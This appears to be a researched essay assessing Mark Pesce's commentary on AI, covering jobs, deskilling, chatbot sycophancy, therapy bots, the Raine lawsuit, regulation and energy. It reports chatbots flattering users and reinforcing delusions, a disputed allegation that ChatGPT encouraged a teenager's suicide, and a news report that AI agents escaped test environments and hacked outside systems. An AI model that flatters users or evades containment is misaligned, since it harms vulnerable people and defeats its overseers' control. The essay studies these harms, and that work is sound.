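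The same post includes a long legal contract, which is much harder to check. Pesce had Claude read it for "landmines", which he says was saving him hundreds of dollars in legal fees. He knew the result would be worse than a lawyer's but decided it was good enough. In 2024 he had told Heavybit that people who could not tell whether an output was hallucinated needed a human expert. He is not a lawyer, and he would not notice a clause that Claude had missed. He adds that many lawyers will be glad to see such dull work go, though he has only heard this second-hand. Even if they are, that would not help Dhanda's niece if she expected to start earning a living from such contracts.

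### Jobs and profits in 2026

Company accounts still give some support to the scepticism of "Always Imperfect". In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Workslop could explain this, but so could companies passing the savings on to customers because of competition, or buying the tools and hardly changing how they worked.

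The employment figures are harder to interpret. In July, EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) introduced an interview with the economist Jed Kolko by saying that AI had so far had little visible effect on labour markets. But a November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

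The report lists AI as a possible cause, but AI cannot be the whole explanation. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and AI agents could barely keep track of a task. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are more likely reasons for the first part of the fall. AI may well account for more of the later part, where Pesce's 2023 reassurance looks weakest.

According to the same report, the gap comes from people employers never hired, rather than from layoffs. Such losses are easy to overlook, as Pesce's own was for six months. Platformer reports, for example, that Meta executive Clara Shih saw agents improve at marketing, distribution and privacy review, and began taking down advertisements for entry-level jobs. But the same article cites a Reuters account of Mark Zuckerberg's plan to cut up to 60% of Meta's staff in 2026, which failed partly because the agents underperformed.

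Fewer beginners would eventually mean fewer people able to check AI's work. Pesce could judge GPT-4's code because he had spent decades writing his own. Even experts may lose the skill if they stop practising. He and Ryan discussed this problem in September 2025 in connection with a study of AI in endoscopy, probably *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed, but these were experienced doctors and the fall took only a few months.

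## What chatbots do to their users, and who should set limits

In 2025 Pesce also became concerned about people who used chatbots for comfort, advice or homework, and he mostly discussed this concern with Kathryn Ryan on Radio New Zealand. RNZ lists an item on 20 March about whether a chatbot is "trying to suck up to you", less than six weeks before OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. Pesce returned to chatbot flattery on 29 May in RNZ's *New technology with Mark Pesce* (2025), which appeared in the podcast's feed four days later as "Can ChatGPT Make You Crazy?"

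### How agreement can reinforce a delusion

In *RNZ Nine to Noon* (2025), Pesce warns that sycophancy is dangerous because agreeing with someone's delusions "only tends to reinforce them", which may amplify an underlying mental illness. This would usually take many messages. If someone tells a chatbot that a neighbour is sending coded signals, and the chatbot suggests why this might be true, the person may treat the reply as a second opinion and come back with a stronger claim. The chatbot's next reply is likely to go further, because a language model continues the text it is given, and that text now includes its own earlier agreement.

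Companies train this habit into chatbots without meaning to. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written reply that agreed with them to a correct one, so training on their ratings rewards flattery. Companies also face commercial pressure. According to ThePrint, users complained that GPT-5 was "cold", and OpenAI soon made it friendlier. But a chatbot that challenged everything would be useless, and chatbots often can't tell when they should push back. In 2023 Pesce had treated chatbots' sensitivity to emotion as something useful, advising Paddy Dhanda's listeners to end a request with "this is very important to my career".

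How much agreement should change someone's mind depends on who is agreeing. Suppose a person gives a strange idea a 10% chance of being true, and a frank friend would agree with it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. The friend's agreement then multiplies the odds by four. If three such friends agreed, each judging independently, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 64:9, or about 88%. A chatbot that agrees equally often with true and false ideas provides no evidence, so the chance should stay at 10%. A person who treated three agreeing replies from it like the agreement of three frank friends would wrongly raise the chance to 88%.

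Knowing about the flattery may not fully protect users. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes an MIT paper, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026). The researchers simulated users who reasoned perfectly and knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and some still became confident in false beliefs. Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which true facts to mention.

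The researchers compare the chatbot to a prosecutor who decides what evidence a judge sees. In the standard example from economics, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor orders a test that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the test works but still convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent. The MIT result comes from a simulation, so it shows that chatbots could mislead careful people in a similar way, but not how often they do.

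The clinical evidence is mostly individual cases. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she was taking prescription stimulants and had gone without sleep. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Hamilton Morrin says the cases his team analysed involved clear delusions but not the hallucinations or disordered thoughts typical of schizophrenia. Stevie Chancellor, another researcher, says there that AI does not create the biological conditions that make people prone to delusions. Pesce's claim that chatbots may amplify an illness fits this evidence better than the episode's title does.

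In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure indicates how many vulnerable people use it but doesn't measure how many it harms.

Sycophancy also affects people who aren't ill. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that the 11 models it tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more, so companies have little commercial reason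 to reduce the flattery.

### Chatbots as therapists

In the June notes, Pesce asks whether people in a mental health crisis should avoid chatbots altogether, but gives no answer. He says mental health professionals are "unified in their call for caution", particularly for under-18s, and contrasts this with Mark Zuckerberg's plan for a therapy bot for every Meta user. Columbia Magazine reports that roughly one in three American adults and nearly 20% of adolescents already seek personal guidance from chatbots. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist the magazine interviewed, says nobody should rely on chatbots for emotional support or therapy.

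The evidence of benefit is better than Pesce's summary suggests. Two months before the broadcast, Heinz and colleagues (2025) published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They gave 106 adults access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put 104 others on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users, much more than in the waiting-list group. However, staff monitored the conversations, and almost any regular attention looks effective compared with a waiting list. The trial supports developing specialised therapy bots for adults, but it does not show that ChatGPT is safe for a distressed teenager.

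General companion apps may help some people too. A commenter on the forum post *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* complains that journalists ignore a study in which 3% of chatbot users credited the bot with preventing a suicide attempt. In that study, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, which is a slightly weaker claim than preventing an attempt. The students had all chosen to use the app, and the study had no comparison group. Even so, banning such apps outright could take away something a few people find vital.

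### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death in San Francisco. PBS News Hour reported the suit amid growing concern about "AI psychosis". The parents allege that Adam confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, and that it encouraged him to kill himself and helped him do it. Pesce's notes to the September rebroadcast and the RNZ page for the original both state these allegations as fact. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had decided between the two accounts by the end of 2025.

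On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is a serious weakness, because lonely teenagers are especially likely to have such conversations. A week later, OpenAI announced parental controls, which Pesce called "long-overdue". The controls only help families who set them up, and a teenager who hides his distress from his parents may also hide an account from them.

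### Does ChatGPT make people stupid?

The July rebroadcast took its question from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), an MIT study of 54 adults from universities around Boston, split into three groups of 18. Over three sessions, one group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and the third with no tools, while headsets recorded electrical activity in their brains. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

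Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connections than the unaided group had by its third session. The researchers suggested that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt".

Critics mostly objected that the study was small. Bucknell University's *You mean, ChatGPT isn't good for your brain?* says that 54 people are "hardly enough to suggest much of anything on humanity". The analyst Mark Vena makes the same point in TechNewsWorld's *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025). In The Conversation, the education researchers Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone raised the more damaging objection that practice alone could explain the gap, because the unaided group had practised writing without tools three times and the ChatGPT users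 were doing it for the first time.

Lower brain activity during a task may also just mean that the task was easier. The Algorithmic Bridge's *MIT Study* calls the findings "surprisingly nuanced", and the researchers asked journalists not to use words like "stupid" and "dumb". The rebroadcast's title, although phrased as a question, therefore went well beyond the study.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment that is more useful for teachers. Nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without GPT-4, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and largely avoided the harm, so both the benefit and the harm depend heavily on how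 the chatbot works.

Pesce had described both kinds of use in October 2024, in the notes to his live interview with Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau of MIT Technology Review. Students had ChatGPT write their essays, and teachers used it to build detailed historical worlds for those students to explore. His third example was a community of 25 AI characters that researchers created. He dates all three to ChatGPT's first two months, but the researchers released their paper in April 2023, more than four months after the launch. He describes the subject as the line between "technology and anthropology" and does not include Bramson-Boudreau's opinions in the notes.

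Pesce and Ryan also discussed whether AI could damage AI. RNZ summarises the question as whether human writing from before 2022 might become more valuable because AI had not touched it. Pesce claims in his notes that an internet full of AI text becomes "increasingly 'toxic'" for the models that learn from it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) did find that models got worse when each generation trained on the previous one's output. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this by adding the AI text to the human text instead of replacing it, which is closer to what happens on the internet.

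### Addictive videos and fake bosses

The September broadcast began with a viral AI video of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline. Pesce predicted that combining AI video with TikTok would be "potent - and addictive". Within a month Meta had launched Vibes, a feed of AI videos, and OpenAI a similar app for its video model, Sora. The launches show that companies saw commercial potential in the combination, but not that viewers became addicted.

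In November he moved on to fraud. RNZ mentions fake receipts that are hard to tell from real ones and voice clones that work in real time, so a "boss" who phones to ask for a transfer may be a criminal. The danger was already well established. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about US$25 million after an employee joined a video call with fake colleagues. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, said that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, up from none a year earlier. A company can defend itself without having to spot the fake, by calling back on a known number or matching receipts to card payments.

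### Rules that strangle and rules that lag

Sycophancy is harder for users to guard against, so the case for outside rules is stronger. In October 2025 Pesce discussed regulation with the researcher Kate Carruthers. In his notes, he asks whether regulators could "strangle AI in the process of regulating it" and whether innovators could outpace every attempt to contain it. The episode's title, "Stop the Woke AI!", refers to President Trump's July 2025 order restricting which AI models federal agencies may buy.

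Both worries can be justified at once if a law defines its target badly, and the notes rightly mention the lack of clear definitions. California's SB 53, which the governor signed a week before the episode, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier, so the threshold was out of date within a year. The European Union's AI Act is more flexible because it sets its threshold for the riskiest models ten times lower and lets the European Commission add models that fall below it.

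The EU has the strongest powers of the three jurisdictions that matter most to the podcast. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission has also worried about holding AI back, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses by more than a year.

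The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments and older laws. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI under its consumer protection powers. California has gone further on companion chatbots with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours to take a break.

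Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them in favour of existing laws. Australia has been stricter about protecting children. In 2025 RNZ reported that the eSafety commissioner wanted to restrict chatbots, and since March 2026 industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content from minors. In October 2025 the government also refused to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission. Pesce and Ryan had discussed the companies' argument that copyright would help China win in March that year.

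So far, general AI laws have fallen behind the technology more than they have held it back. Rules about particular harms have come faster, partly because a legislator who wants to protect suicidal teenagers doesn't need to define intelligence or guess how much computing power next year's models will use.

### Electricity and the climate

Pesce and Mick Liubinskas, chief executive of the climate technology organisation ClimateSalad, discussed whether the data-centre boom was prudent. Pesce writes in the notes that demand for electricity has "skyrocketed", but gives no figures. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected them to use around 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, growth of nearly 15% a year. These figures include all data-centre computing, such as video streaming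 and online storage, so AI's share is smaller.

"Skyrocketed" is therefore a fair description of data centres' electricity use, but not of the world's. The IEA expected data centres to account for less than a tenth of the growth in global demand to 2030. They use a much larger share of electricity in places where they cluster. In Ireland they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office.

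Individual restraint would make little difference. In 2023 Pesce told Dhanda's listeners that adding "be brief" to a question cuts computing time by 30 to 50%. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours. If asking for brevity halved that energy use, someone who asked 100 questions a day would save about 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what a small electric heater uses in an evening. Where companies build data centres and what powers them matter far more, and governments already control much of that through planning and grid connections.

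### Companies, insurers and Pesce's own view

Pesce's comments on who should set limits suggest more sympathy for responsible companies than for governments. In *RNZ Nine to Noon Replay* (2026), he describes how Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. The government threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which Pesce calls "basically, an enemy of the state". He writes that Anthropic "held fast" and that this changed the politics of AI. A month later, he asked whether other companies would be as responsible with models that can hack into protected systems. The weakness of relying on companies is that one firm's restraint does not bind its rivals.

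In August 2026 he told listeners that letting agents rewrite their own guiding instructions might make things "a bit more chaotic and unpredictable", but that this was probably "a price well worth paying". He offered no evidence about how serious the effects would be, and they may fall on people who didn't choose the agent.

In 2026, he and Rob Tercek discussed another way to set limits. The Futurists lists private insurance as a way to price AI risk, along with the reasons governments will avoid measuring that risk. An insurer would charge a company according to the harm it expected the company's chatbot to cause. If a chatbot had a one in ten million chance per user each year of leading to a $10 million court award, cover would cost at least $1 per user a year, or $800 million a year for 800 million users. The company could save money by making the chatbot safer, without officials having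 to specify the design.

But insurers price only harms that someone has to pay for, so the method depends on courts holding companies liable in cases such as the Raines'. Insurers also need enough past claims to estimate the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies.
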